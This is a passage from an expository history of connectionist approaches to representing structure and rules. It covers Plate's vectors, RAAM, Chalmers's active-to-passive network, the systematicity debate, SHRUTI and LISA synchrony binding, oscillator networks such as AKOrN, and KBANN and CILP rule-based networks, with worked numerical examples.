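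Plate's method has two other problems. Circular convolution gives the same result in any order, so when one statement about causing is nested inside another, the agent of the object can't be distinguished from the object of the agent. Plate proposed giving each verb its own roles, which removes most such cases, and pointed to variants of convolution in which order matters. The second problem is that the method requires random numbers, which seems to conflict with the main attraction of distributed representations, that similar items have similar patterns. Plate's solution was to give each feature a random vector and represent an item as the sum of its features' vectors. Mark's vector is the sum of a vector for being, a vector for person and a vector unique to Mark, and it resembles the vectors of other people because they include the first two as well.

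Plate simulated two small machines with vectors of 1,024 numbers. One picks the role that best suits a given filler. The other reads out a long sequence stored in chunks, though Plate had to direct its steps by hand. He recommended the vectors for small, cohesive structures, such as the spelling of a word, and advised against them for long unstructured lists.

### Learning to pack and unpack trees

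In *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory* (1988), Jordan Pollack of New Mexico State University introduced a network, usually called RAAM, that learns its own codes. It has an input layer for two vectors, a hidden layer the size of one of them, and an output layer the size of the input. Backpropagation trains the network to reproduce its input, so the hidden layer has to carry enough information to rebuild both vectors.

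Brandeis University's *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding* uses the tree (E (F G)) as an example. The network first takes in F and G, and its hidden layer produces a vector, a. It then takes in E and a and produces b, the code for the whole tree. To unpack the tree, the output half of the network turns b into E and a, then a into F and G. It also needs a test for when to stop, because a packed subtree like a and a word like E are both vectors.

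In a RAAM, the connections from the left and right input slots serve as roles, because an item affects the hidden layer differently depending on which slot it occupies. The designer therefore doesn't choose role vectors. As in Plate's method, the vector for a tree stays the same size however deep the tree is, and the network learns the code from the trees it has to represent.

RAAM's weak point was learning. Plate described it as slow and found that the codes worked very unevenly on new items and structures. In *High Capacity RAAM*, Pollack later attributed the network's limited capacity to its yes-or-no test for when to stop, and proposed a different test. *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations* describes another version, with a different learning rule and units without a squashing function. Its capacity was orders of magnitude higher than that of a RAAM trained with backpropagation,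 and it could represent new structures as combinations of codes it had already learned.

### Changing a sentence without unpacking it

David Chalmers used a RAAM to test whether a network could work directly on packed codes. He formed all 125 active sentences possible with five names and five verbs, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive versions, such as "Michael is loved by John". Every word had its own unit, 13 in all. Because his trees had three branches at each point, his RAAM had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. It learned to pack all 250 sentences into vectors of 13 numbers and to unpack them correctly.

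Chalmers then trained a second network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to turn the packed code of an active sentence into the packed code of its passive version. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences, using the RAAM to unpack the outputs. All 50 were correct, and a network trained to turn passive sentences into active ones also got every test sentence right. A network that had merely memorised the 75 pairs would not be expected to do better than chance on new ones.

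Chalmers's perfect scores came from a narrow test. The RAAM had already learned to encode all 250 sentences, including those in the test, so only the second network had to handle anything new. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on just a sample of the sentences, it generalised much less well. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* traced this to his one-unit codes for words, and reported perfect generalisation from 30% of the sentences once words had distributed codes. Because 75 of the 125 sentences were used in training, each name had almost certainly appeared there both as the actor and as the one acted on, so the test did not show that the network could use a familiar name in a new position.

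Chalmers wanted to show that a network with this ability could exist, not to model how people learn, since nobody needs to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. To form the passive, a classical program first has to take the sentence apart, find the subject and the object, and put them in their new places. His second network never recovered the words, so he concluded that it did not implement the classical procedure.

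### Can a part that isn't there cause anything?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky that a tensor product, unlike a classical expression on a tape, does not physically contain its parts. The vector for cats is a component of the sentence's code only in the mathematical sense that 2 and 3 are components of 5. They argued that because the vector is not physically present, it cannot cause anything, and so it cannot explain why the system treats related sentences alike.

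The worked example illustrates their point. The activities for "cats chase dogs" are 5, 4, 5 and 3, and neither the pattern for cats, (1, 2), nor the pattern for dogs, (3, 1), appears among them. The same four numbers also encode quite different fillers and roles, such as (5, 5) in the role (1, 0) with (4, 3) in the role (0, 1), so the activities alone don't identify cats and dogs as the real parts.

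A network can still process the code as if the parts were there. To swap the chaser and the chased, it keeps the second number in each row and replaces the first with three times the second, minus the first. The rows (5, 4) and (5, 3) become (7, 4) and (4, 3), which is the code for "dogs chase cats". The same fixed connections swap any two fillers, including ones the network has never encountered, and the units never hold the pattern for cats or dogs separately.

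Smolensky, who replied most fully in 1995, accepted the objection's point that only the activities and connections cause anything, but argued that the constituents still explain what the network does. In the swap, the multiplication causes the output. It gives the right answer for every pair of fillers because the connections exchange the two role vectors, and that explanation has to mention roles and fillers. On this view, the symbolic description is right about which function the network computes but wrong about the steps.

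The swap and Chalmers's network both seem to be good counterexamples to the claim that parts must be physically present for processing to respect structure. They do not meet Fodor and McLaughlin's other demand, that an architecture should make systematicity necessary. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's by this standard, though this may reflect the standard as much as the systems. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* defended the classical side on different grounds. It conceded that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails but maintained that their conclusion survives the examples of Smolensky and Chalmers. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print by 1994 that a network had explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

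Charles Dolan and Smolensky used tensor products to rebuild Touretzky and Hinton's production system, which is plainly classical. Their version did the same job and could also choose between competing rules. Smolensky presented it as evidence that the method worked in a running model and that a system built on tensor products would be simpler to analyse and implement. But he had also warned that networks that merely implement symbolic systems, though faster and more tolerant of faulty hardware, would be "just as brittle" as the originals. He wanted networks that worked on a whole structure at once and weighed many soft constraints together, which the production system did not test because it applied explicit rules.

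### Where the roles come from

Smolensky gave the first exact account of how a vector can represent a structure. He showed when a network can recover every part without error and how the errors grow when it cannot. His theory also covers most earlier network codes for structured data as special cases, from codes with one unit per letter and position to the shared units of Touretzky and Hinton's memory.

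The theory explains much less about learning. Smolensky noted that backpropagation can adjust role vectors for a particular task, and he devised a procedure that finds the role vectors from which a network can recover fillers with the least error. Both methods required a person to supply a list of roles and a rule for deciding which item fills each one. The list is obvious for strings and trees, but for an English sentence it amounts to a theory of grammar. As the examples of birds, worms, cats and dogs show, a bad choice of roles makes different meanings indistinguishable.

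Smolensky anticipated the objection that networks should discover their own representations, as children apparently do. He answered that the learning methods of 1990 were too weak for this, and that even if a network succeeded, someone would still have to work out how its representations encoded structure. Both points have held up fairly well. Networks did eventually learn to handle language without anyone giving them roles, and researchers now use his theory to study how they do it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, closely approximated the internal vectors of trained language models with tensor products. Their basic procedure learns the filler and role vectors from the model under study, but the researchers still propose which roles to look for.

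Plate's approach is also used in engineering, as one of the foundations of vector-symbolic architectures, also called hyperdimensional computing. These methods store and combine records as long random vectors, though the user still has to decide what the roles are. Binding and adding the vectors takes only simple arithmetic that tolerates errors in individual numbers, which makes the approach attractive for low-power hardware.

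## Can the timing of signals bind variables?

Smolensky's and Plate's vectors record a binding in the activity levels of units, but other researchers recorded it in the timing of that activity. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg, at a Max Planck Institute in Göttingen, proposed that neurons signal that features belong together by firing at the same time, an idea Peter Milner had put forward in 1974. For example, the units for red and square might fire together, and the units for blue and circle might fire together a few thousandths of a second later. If the two pairs keep alternating, the four units record which colour goes with which shape, and the network needs no unit for "red square".

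### Facts and rules in SHRUTI

Shastri and Ajjanagadde, at the University of Pennsylvania, used this idea to build a network that applies rules with several variables. They gave the first full account in *From Simple Associations to Systemic Reasoning* (1990). The journal version, *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993), calls the model SHRUTI.

Shastri and Ajjanagadde wanted to explain how people draw everyday conclusions so quickly. In one version of Little Red Riding Hood, the wolf is about to attack when he hears woodcutters nearby, so he decides to wait. Readers understand why at once, though the explanation has many steps: the wolf would have to approach the girl, she would scream, the woodcutters would hear her and come to help, and they might hurt him. Shastri and Ajjanagadde called such thinking reflexive reasoning. They argued that, since people may know millions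 of facts and rules, the time it takes can depend only on the number of steps in the chain, not on the amount of stored knowledge.

In SHRUTI, each object and each role in a relation has its own unit. "Give" has three roles: giver, recipient and thing given. All active units fire at the same rate, but each object's unit fires at its own moment in the cycle, called its phase. To represent "John gave Mary a book", the giver unit fires in step with John's unit, the recipient unit with Mary's and the thing-given unit with the book's.

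A rule is a set of connections between roles. For "if x gives y something, y owns it", one connection runs from recipient to owner and another from thing given to thing owned. A unit that receives a rhythmic signal starts firing in step with it, so the owner unit soon fires in step with Mary. The rule "owners can sell what they own" passes the same phases on:

| Phase | Object | Roles at the start | Roles after two rules |
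|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | giver | giver |
| 2 | Mary | recipient | recipient, owner, possible seller |
| 3 | the book | thing given | thing given, thing owned, thing for sale |

The network now represents Mary as owning the book and being able to sell it. Mary remains the value through both rules because her phase stays the same. The network needs no unit to store the pairing of Mary with "owner" and no connection between them, so any object can fill any role. All the rules that apply can pass on their phases at the same time, whereas Touretzky and Hinton's DCPS had to apply its rules one by one.

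### Answering a question

The same wiring, with connections running from conclusions back to conditions, can answer questions. Suppose the network stores three facts: John gave Mary the book, John bought a car, and Mary owns a ball. The question is whether Mary can sell the book. The possible-seller unit fires in step with Mary and the thing-for-sale unit in step with the book. The phases then spread backwards through the rules, including a third rule that buyers own what they buy:

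| Cycle | Question in the network | Stored facts about that relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can Mary sell the book? | none |
| 2 | Does Mary own the book? | Mary owns a ball: no match |
| 3 | Did someone give Mary the book? | John gave Mary the book: match |
| 3 | Did Mary buy the book? | John bought a car: no match |

Each stored fact has a detector that switches on only if it receives an unbroken signal for a whole cycle. The signal comes from a unit that is active whenever the network is processing a query about that relation. Each role unit interrupts the signal when it fires, unless the object named in the stored fact fires at the same moment and cancels the interruption. In cycle 2, the thing-owned unit fires in step with the book. The ball named in the stored fact is silent, so nothing cancels the interruption and the detector stays off. In cycle 3, Mary and the book cancel the interruptions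 from the recipient and thing-given units. The giver unit is silent because the question leaves the giver unspecified, so it interrupts nothing. The detector switches on, and its signal travels back through "own" to "can sell" as a yes.

Adding a million rules would not slow the search, because it spreads along all of them at once. The time needed to answer yes is proportional to the length of the shortest chain of rules that proves it. If no signal comes back within a fixed time, the answer is no. The number of units grows only in proportion to the number of facts and rules.

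### What SHRUTI cannot do

No system can draw every valid conclusion this quickly, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde compared such a system to a perpetual motion machine. SHRUTI's speed depends on three restrictions.

The first limit is on the number of objects, because each needs its own phase. *Neurally Motivated Constraints on the Working Memory Capacity of a Production System* (Shastri, 1992) estimated this number from recordings of the cat's visual cortex. The slowest rhythms there had a cycle of about 28 milliseconds, and two neurons could count as synchronous if one fired up to about 3 milliseconds before or after the other. Each phase therefore needs a window of about 6 milliseconds, so a cycle has room for about five objects. Narrower windows would fit more, but the phases would begin to overlap, and Shastri put the upper limit at about ten. Any number of roles can share a phase, so five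 objects can take part in many facts.

Shastri thought it remarkable that this range is so close to seven plus or minus two, George Miller's estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. But he warned against confusing the memory used in reflexive reasoning with the memory that short-term memory tests measure, and this distinction weakens the comparison.

The second restriction limits how many times the network can use one relation at once. With a single set of role units, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Tom" would put both John and Mary in the lover role at the same time. SHRUTI therefore needs several copies of each relation, and the number of units for a rule grows with the square of the number of copies. Shastri predicted a limit of about three copies. Shastri and Ajjanagadde invited doubters to read these sentences once and then say who loves whom: Susan loves Tom,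 John loves Lisa, Tom loves Mary, and Clara loves Tom.

The third restriction is on the form of rules. When SHRUTI answers questions, a variable that appears twice in a rule's conditions must also appear in its conclusion, and the question must give it a value. The rule "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" breaks this requirement because y isn't in the conclusion. If asked whether Victoria is Colin's grandparent, the network would test whether Victoria is a parent of someone and whether someone is a parent of Colin. Neither "someone" has a phase, so the network can't check that they are the same person. It can apply such rules when it reasons forwards from facts, because the person in the middle then has a phase. Shastri and Ajjanagadde replied that people are not good at this kind of reasoning in general either, and that familiar cases, such as canaries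 being birds and birds being animals, have dedicated connections.

The designer also has to wire in the rules. Shastri and Ajjanagadde offered no account of how a network could learn them.

A rival network, Trent Lange and Michael Dyer's ROBIN, avoided the limit on objects by giving each object a permanent signature, a particular activity level that units pass from role to role. Shastri and Ajjanagadde objected that this requires units to send and compare very precise numbers. Lange and Dyer defended signatures in a commentary, *Parallel reasoning in structured connectionist networks*, and argued that SHRUTI would run out of phases. In his reply, *Temporal synchrony, dynamic bindings, and Shruti*, Shastri said that they had misunderstood what counts as an object. Tweety, for example, takes up one phase even if the network represents him as a canary, a bird and an animal.

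### Is it as fast as people are?

Shastri also used realistic neural timing to simulate how long SHRUTI would take to answer questions. SHRUTI stored the fact that John bought a Rolls-Royce. Confirming this fact took 140 milliseconds. Answering whether John owns a car took 420 milliseconds, because it needed a rule and the knowledge that a Rolls-Royce is a car. Answering whether he can sell a car needed one more rule and took 740 milliseconds. At several hundred words a minute, a person reads about four words in that time.

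These times are plausible, but Shastri did not compare them with measurements of people answering the same questions. He noted that experiments supported fast, automatic inference when readers connect one sentence with another, but that the evidence was mixed on whether readers predict what will happen next in the same way.

The estimates of speed and capacity are also based on different cycle lengths, and a longer cycle allows more objects but slows reasoning. The simulated times are based on a 20-millisecond cycle, which has room for only three windows of 6 milliseconds. With the 28-millisecond cycle that allows five objects, the same 37 cycles would take just over a second instead of 740 milliseconds.

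### Analogies in LISA

SHRUTI has one unit per object, so it gains nothing from similarities between objects. *Distributed Representations of Structure* (1997), by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, combined synchrony with distributed representations in LISA, a model of how people find and use analogies. In LISA, John is a pattern over units for features such as "human" and "male", and "lover" is a pattern over other units. To represent "John loves Mary", John's units fire together with the lover units, then Mary's units fire together with the beloved units.

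Hummel and Holyoak argued that binding by synchrony preserves similarity better than tensor products do. *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* (Holyoak and Hummel, 2000) compares the two methods on a scale where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated patterns score 0. Suppose John fills two unrelated roles, such as runner and eater. In a tensor product, the similarity of the two bindings is the similarity of the fillers times the similarity of the roles, or 1 × 0 = 0. Synchrony adds patterns instead of multiplying them, so the similarity of the bindings is the average of the filler and role similarities, or 0.5, if all the patterns have the same length. A network can still recover John from a tensor product given the role, but comparing the two bindings does not show that they involve the same person.

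To compare two stories, LISA activates a few statements from one of them, one role-filler pair at a time. Each pair activates its features, and units in the other story compete to respond. When a unit responds strongly, LISA strengthens a connection between it and the active unit in the first story, and this connection guides later matches. LISA retrieves a story from memory in the same way, but without strengthening these connections.

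This was meant to explain why people often miss useful analogies. In an experiment by Mark Keane, people had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Of those who had earlier read a similar story about a surgeon, 88% remembered it, compared with only 12% of those who had read about a general capturing a fortress. Once Keane reminded them of the story, about 86% of each group found the solution. People thus retrieve stories mainly by surface similarity but rely more on structure when matching them to a problem. LISA was the first model to explain both with one mechanism.

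LISA can keep only a few role-filler pairs separate at once, enough for about two or three statements. Hummel and Holyoak proposed that people have this limit too. Earlier programs matched analogies of almost any size with equal ease. One of them, ACME, quickly solved a puzzle that involves matching three boys with three dogs, and the boys' properties with the dogs'. Bill is smart and tall, Steve is smart, and Tom is timid and tall, while Rover is hungry and friendly, Fido is hungry, and Blackie is frisky and friendly. Six of eight students solved it within three minutes, but people seem to work through it step by step, starting by noticing that only Steve and Fido have a single property.

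A model that handles only a few statements at a time should also be sensitive to their order, and Keane and colleagues had found that people matched analogies more accurately when the order led them to a correct first match. Limited capacity could also explain why children manage more complex analogies as their working memory grows. But these findings came before the model, so LISA explained them but did not predict them. They also provide little support for synchrony in particular. Hummel and Holyoak said that any method of temporary binding has a limited capacity, and that they were not committed to synchrony.

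### Does the brain bind by synchrony?

The best early evidence came from vision. In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Neurons responding to distant parts of one long moving bar fired in step. They synchronised less when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and not at all when the bars moved in opposite directions. In Shastri's summary of this work, the rhythms ran at 35 to 80 cycles a second, and neurons could synchronise within a few cycles and stay synchronised for several hundred milliseconds, about as long as a reflexive inference should last.

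In an influential 1999 critique, Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon argued that synchrony could at most label features that belong together, and does not explain how the brain works out which ones do. They also pointed out that a cortical neuron receives so many signals that many arrive together by chance, which would make meaningful synchrony hard to detect. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner tested whether synchrony binds features by showing monkeys two overlapping striped patterns that could look like one moving surface or like two sliding over each other. Neurons were no more synchronised when the patterns looked like one surface. In 2010 Supratim Ray and John Maunsell found that the frequency of the rhythm depends on contrast, so neurons responding to different parts of a single object can oscillate at different frequencies, which makes it hard for them to stay in step.

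Neurons do synchronise, but it is doubtful that the brain groups visual features this way. The evidence that synchrony binds people to roles in a sentence or a rule is much weaker, and Shastri and Ajjanagadde did not claim that the brain works like SHRUTI.

Synchrony also lasts only while the neurons fire, so both SHRUTI and LISA need permanent units to store facts. In *Variable binding by synaptic strength change* (2009), Huyck simulated an alternative in which the connections between neurons strengthen quickly and then fade. These bindings outlast the firing, and a network can hold many more of them, but they take longer to form. Huyck thought a brain could use both methods. Researchers have continued to develop timing models of working memory. Leon's *A Survey of Brain-Inspired Mechanisms for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) describes one in which slower rhythms hold more bindings, as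 in SHRUTI.

### Oscillators in deep learning

Deep learning researchers used the idea to group image features into objects. In 2022 Sindy Löwe and colleagues trained a network whose units each output a complex number, which has a size and an angle. The size shows how strongly a feature is present, and the angle works like a phase. They trained it only to reproduce images containing a few simple shapes, but features of the same object ended up with similar angles. A 2023 version replaced the complex numbers with higher-dimensional vectors and could group objects in photographs when it started from the features of a pretrained vision network.

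Other networks use the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how oscillators synchronise. Each oscillator has an angle θ, which changes at the rate

ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ω is the oscillator's natural frequency and K the strength of the connection between two oscillators. A positive K pulls two angles together and a negative K pushes them apart.

Porfir, Haverkort and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Sudoku Using Oscillatory Neural Networks*, represented each cell of a Sudoku puzzle with one oscillator, whose phase stands for a digit, and encoded the rules in the connections between oscillators. The network did better than a Hopfield network, especially on puzzles with up to 20 empty cells, but it became less reliable as the number of empty cells rose.

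AKOrN, introduced by Takeru Miyato, Löwe and others in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), learns its connections from examples. It replaces ordinary units with vectors of fixed length that rotate towards or away from one another over a series of steps. After training on Sudoku puzzles with 39 to 50 empty cells, it solved every test puzzle of the same kind. On a separate, harder set it solved 89.5%, more than the other methods in the comparison, including a standard transformer. Its accuracy rose when it ran for more than the 16 steps used in training. AKOrN also groups objects in photographs without labels, better than earlier networks that mark objects by phase.

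The Sudoku result is strong evidence that rotating units help a network search for a solution that satisfies many constraints. It is weaker evidence about binding, because each cell has a fixed place in the network, which never has to attach a new object to a variable. Later work has also moved away from rhythm. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) uses a modified AKOrN on Sudoku and mazes, and its main version omits the natural frequencies. Without them, a unit rotates only when others push or pull it, so the units settle into agreement, much as in a Hopfield network, instead of taking turns as they do in SHRUTI.

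## Can rules be built into a network and then improved by training?

SHRUTI depended on its designer to wire in the right rules, and the network could not correct a wrong one. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, gave up variables and asked whether training could fix rules that were only roughly right. Their system, KBANN, described most fully in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994), uses one program to turn propositional rules into a network that gives the same answers. Backpropagation then trains the network on examples, and another program turns the trained network back into rules that an expert can read and reuse.

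### From a rule to a set of weights

KBANN represents the rule "C if A and B and not D" by connecting the units for A, B and D to a unit for C. Conditions that must be true get a weight of w, and those that must be false get −w. The threshold is (P − ½)w, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Towell and Shavlik found that w = 4 worked well, which gives this rule weights of 4, 4 and −4 and a threshold of 6.

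| Units that are on | Total input minus threshold | Activity of C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.88 |
| A, B and D | −2 | 0.12 |
| A | −2 | 0.12 |
| none | −6 | 0.002 |

With a second rule, "C if E and F", KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit and connects both units to C. The unit for C has a threshold of w/2, so either hidden unit is enough to switch it on. If A, B, E and F all fed directly into C, A with E would produce the same total as A with B, and C would switch on when neither rule applied.

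Building a network from logical rules is close to what McCulloch and Pitts had done in 1943, and Towell and Shavlik claimed only that training such a network was new. Because an expert's rules may leave out something that matters, their system, KBANN, adds input units for features that the expert thinks relevant but the rules don't mention. It also connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, giving a weight of zero to connections that the rules don't specify. It then adds a tiny random number to every weight. This doesn't affect the initial answers, but without it, units with identical connections would receive identical corrections and could never learn to respond differently.

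### What training changes

Suppose that C is actually false whenever another unit, G, is on, and the expert's rule omits this. For an example with A, B and G on, C has an activity of 0.88, and the desired value is 0. With the usual squared error, the error changes at a rate of only 0.09 as the unit's total input changes, because a unit close to 1 barely responds to its input. A KBANN network starts out confident whether it is right or wrong, so its worst mistakes would be slow to fix. Towell and Shavlik used a different measure, cross-entropy:

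−[d log a + (1 − d) log(1 − a)]

where a is the unit's activity and d the desired value. With natural logarithms, the rate becomes a − d, which is 0.88 here, nearly ten times larger.

With a step size of 0.1, the weights from A, B and G each fall by 0.088 and the threshold rises by 0.088. Other examples, with A and B on, G off and C true, raise the weights from A and B again but don't change the weight from G. After many examples, the weight from G is clearly negative, as if someone had added "and not G" to the rule.

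Training can also loosen a rule. A rule with six positive conditions starts with a threshold of 22, so all six must be true. If the threshold drops to 14, any four are enough. Rules that require at least M of N conditions are called M-of-N rules, and they explain much of KBANN's success.

### Recognising promoters

Towell and Shavlik's best-known test used promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene, where an enzyme attaches to start reading the gene. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 DNA letters long. Their colleague Michiel Noordewier took 14 rules from the biological literature. According to these rules, a promoter needs the right letters in two regions, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene's starting point, and a suitable "conformation", or twist, of the DNA. The rules were so strict that none of the 106 sequences satisfied them.

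For each sequence in turn, the researchers trained on the other 105 and tested on the one left out. The public record of the data set, *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1987), lists the errors from a 1990 test:

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Backpropagation without rules, one hidden layer | 8 |
| Filters that the biologist Michael O'Neill designed by hand | 12 |
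| Nearest neighbour, which compares a sequence with the three most similar examples | 13 |
| ID3, which learns a decision tree | 19 |

KBANN made half as many errors as an ordinary network, but the difference was only four sequences. Its advantage was clearer when training examples were scarce. In the 1994 paper, it needed about 15 examples to come within five percentage points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. KBANN was also at least five percentage points more accurate than two programs that repair rules without a network.

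Towell and Shavlik also trained KBANN on a larger problem, finding splice junctions, which are the boundaries of the stretches of genetic sequence that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. The initial rules classified 61% of the 3,190 examples correctly. KBANN did much better than an ordinary network when both were trained on a few examples, but about two percentage points worse when both were trained on the largest set. One explanation Towell and Shavlik offered was that the rules kept the network from finding a very different solution.

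The researchers also tested why the rules helped. A network with KBANN's connections but random weights did worse than KBANN, and so did an ordinary network connected mainly to the inputs that the rules mention. The rules therefore helped by identifying both useful inputs and useful intermediate concepts. KBANN still beat an ordinary network after the researchers added one irrelevant condition to the rules for every two real ones, but reversing 30% of the conditions made it worse than a network with no rules.

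*On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, by Julio Ortega, showed that the promoter problem was easier than it looked. Ortega dropped the conformation rules and let each remaining rule apply when all but two of its conditions were true. This classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly, or 93.4%, with no training. He had chosen the number two by looking at all the examples, so this wasn't a fair test. But when a program picked the number from 85 examples and applied it to the other 21, it averaged 92.5%, the same accuracy that KBANN reached after 80 examples.

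A program that adjusted one number could therefore match the network. The promoter test is good evidence that roughly correct rules are useful, but it does little to show that a neural network is the best way to improve them. However, Ortega knew which changes to try partly because of earlier experiments with KBANN.

### Reading the rules back out

The last step, extracting rules from the trained network, is the hardest because the network has thousands of weights. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compares two methods for doing this. Both treat each unit as either on or off and assume that it still stands for the same concept after training.

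The older method, called SUBSET, looks for every combination of inputs that is sure to push a unit over its threshold and writes each one as a rule. The number of rules can become very large. For example, expressing "at least five of these ten conditions" takes 252 separate rules.

Their own method, MofN, groups connections with similar weights and gives each group its average weight. Suppose a unit with a threshold of 11 has three weights that average 6.1 and four that average 1.1. Two strong inputs add up to 12.2, which exceeds the threshold, but one strong input and all four weak ones reach only 10.5. The weak inputs never change the outcome, so MofN drops them and writes the rule as "at least two of these three". It then retrains the thresholds, with the weights fixed, to correct any errors the averaging introduced.

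| Method | Promoters: agreement with the network | Splice junctions: agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSET | 87% | 86% |
| MofN | 99% | 93% |

These figures measure fidelity, which is how often the rules give the same answer as the network on the training examples. SUBSET needed 322 rules to reach 87% on promoters. When Towell and Shavlik cut the list to about three dozen so that a person could read it, its accuracy fell to 75%. MofN produced only nine rules from a promoter network of about 3,000 connections, and they were about as accurate as the network. But several of the nine are weighted sums of matching letters, and Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky".

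The rules showed that training had loosened the requirements for the two binding regions and that the network did not use conformation at all, which suggested that biologists had overrated conformation. The rules were much less useful for explaining the network's mistakes. The MofN rules gave the same wrong answer on only 10% of the training examples that the promoter network got wrong.

The extraction experiments also showed a weakness in training. On an artificial puzzle with a known solution, Towell and Shavlik started networks from 15 slightly wrong versions of the correct rule. In seven cases the network could not learn even its training examples, though an ordinary network with random starting weights could solve the puzzle.

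MofN relies on the orderly structure that KBANN builds into a network. Mark Craven and Shavlik avoided this requirement with TREPAN, presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN ignores the weights, runs inputs through the network, and builds a decision tree from the outputs. This can work for any network, but the tree describes only the network's behavior, not its hidden units. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) searched for M-of-N rules inside modern image classifiers. Short rules described the final layer almost perfectly, but it was often impossible to find rules for the inner layers that were both short and accurate.

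### Running a logic program in a loop

KBANN's networks pass activity once from input to output, so they cannot handle rules that feed back into each other. In 1994, Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke solved a more general problem by turning a logic program, a list of if-then rules and facts, into a network that carries out one step of inference on the whole program at once. As Bader and Hitzler describe it, the network has an input unit and an output unit for each statement and a hidden unit for each rule. A hidden unit switches on when all its rule's conditions are met, and an output unit switches on when the hidden unit of at least one rule that concludes its statement is on.

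Hölldobler and Kalinke proved that two layers are not enough, for the same reason that a network without hidden units could not pick out red squares and blue circles.

Connecting each output unit back to the corresponding input unit lets the network continue reasoning. For example, suppose a program has the fact A and three rules: "B if A", "C if A and B", and "D if C and not E". All the units are initially off.

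| Pass | True at the input | True at the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | A |
| 2 | A | A, B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The network has now settled on the meaning of the program, which is the set of statements the program makes true. If no rule contains "not", each pass adds at least one statement until the network settles, so it needs at most one more pass than there are statements. Unlike the symmetric energy networks, it cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Programs with "not" need restrictions because the network may otherwise never settle. With the single rule "A if not A", for example, the unit for A switches on and off forever.

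### Making the loop trainable

Hölldobler and Kalinke used units that are either on or off, which backpropagation cannot train. Smooth units can be trained, but their small errors build up as activity goes round the loop. With KBANN's weights, a rule with two conditions outputs 0.88 when both are fully true. When both conditions are at 0.88, the output is 0.74, and when both are at 0.74, it is 0.48. The value of a true statement therefore falls below 0.5 after three steps.

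Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha worked out how large the weights must be to prevent this. Their system, CILP, appears in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999). Activities run from −1 to 1. Anything above a chosen level, A, counts as true, and anything below −A counts as false. If k is the largest number of conditions in any rule, or of rules with the same conclusion, A must exceed (k − 1)/(k + 1), and the weights must be at least

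W = 2 ln[(1 + A)/(1 − A)] / [k(A − 1) + A + 1]

For k = 2 and A = 0.5, W is about 4.4, and a rule with two conditions gets a threshold of 3.3. If both conditions are only just true, at 0.5, the total is 2.2 + 2.2 − 3.3 = 1.1, which gives an activity of 0.5, still true. If one is fully true and the other only just false, the total is 4.4 − 2.2 − 3.3 = −1.1, which gives −0.5, still false. The values therefore stay clearly true or false however many times activity goes round the loop. The proof covers the network as first built, before training changes the weights.

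Garcez and Zaverucha tested CILP on the same two DNA problems as KBANN and reported that it compared well with the main neural, symbolic and hybrid systems of the time. This adds little to the case for networks, because Ortega's result applies to the promoter data whichever system is used. Garcez and Zaverucha later extended CILP to programs that distinguish statements known to be false from those not shown to be true, which lets a designer write default rules. With Victor da Silva, of a Brazilian electricity research centre, they tried this version on fault diagnosis in a simplified power plant. *Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System to Power System Diagnosis* (Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva) describes the results as good but preliminary.

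### The propositional fixation

All these networks treat each statement as a single unit. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had objected to this "propositional fixation" of connectionism in a 1988 reply to Smolensky. In the connectionist examples he knew, the basic facts were all properties of one fixed object, and the network could only combine them.

KBANN's DNA rules illustrate this criticism. One promoter rule matches the letters TATAAT starting 14 positions before the gene, and another matches the same letters starting 13 positions before it. A single rule with a variable for the position could replace both. The splice-junction rules need the category "C or T" at each of 60 positions, which takes 120 separate rules in KBANN. Towell and Shavlik thought KBANN was unlikely to handle variables soon, because they knew of no suitable way to bind them in a network.

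The Hölldobler and Kalinke network has the same limit, and a first-order program can require infinitely many units. A finite network can include only some of the cases. Anthony Seda and Máire Lane proved that, for certain programs, a large enough finite selection approximates the full program as closely as desired, but the network does not cover cases outside the selection.

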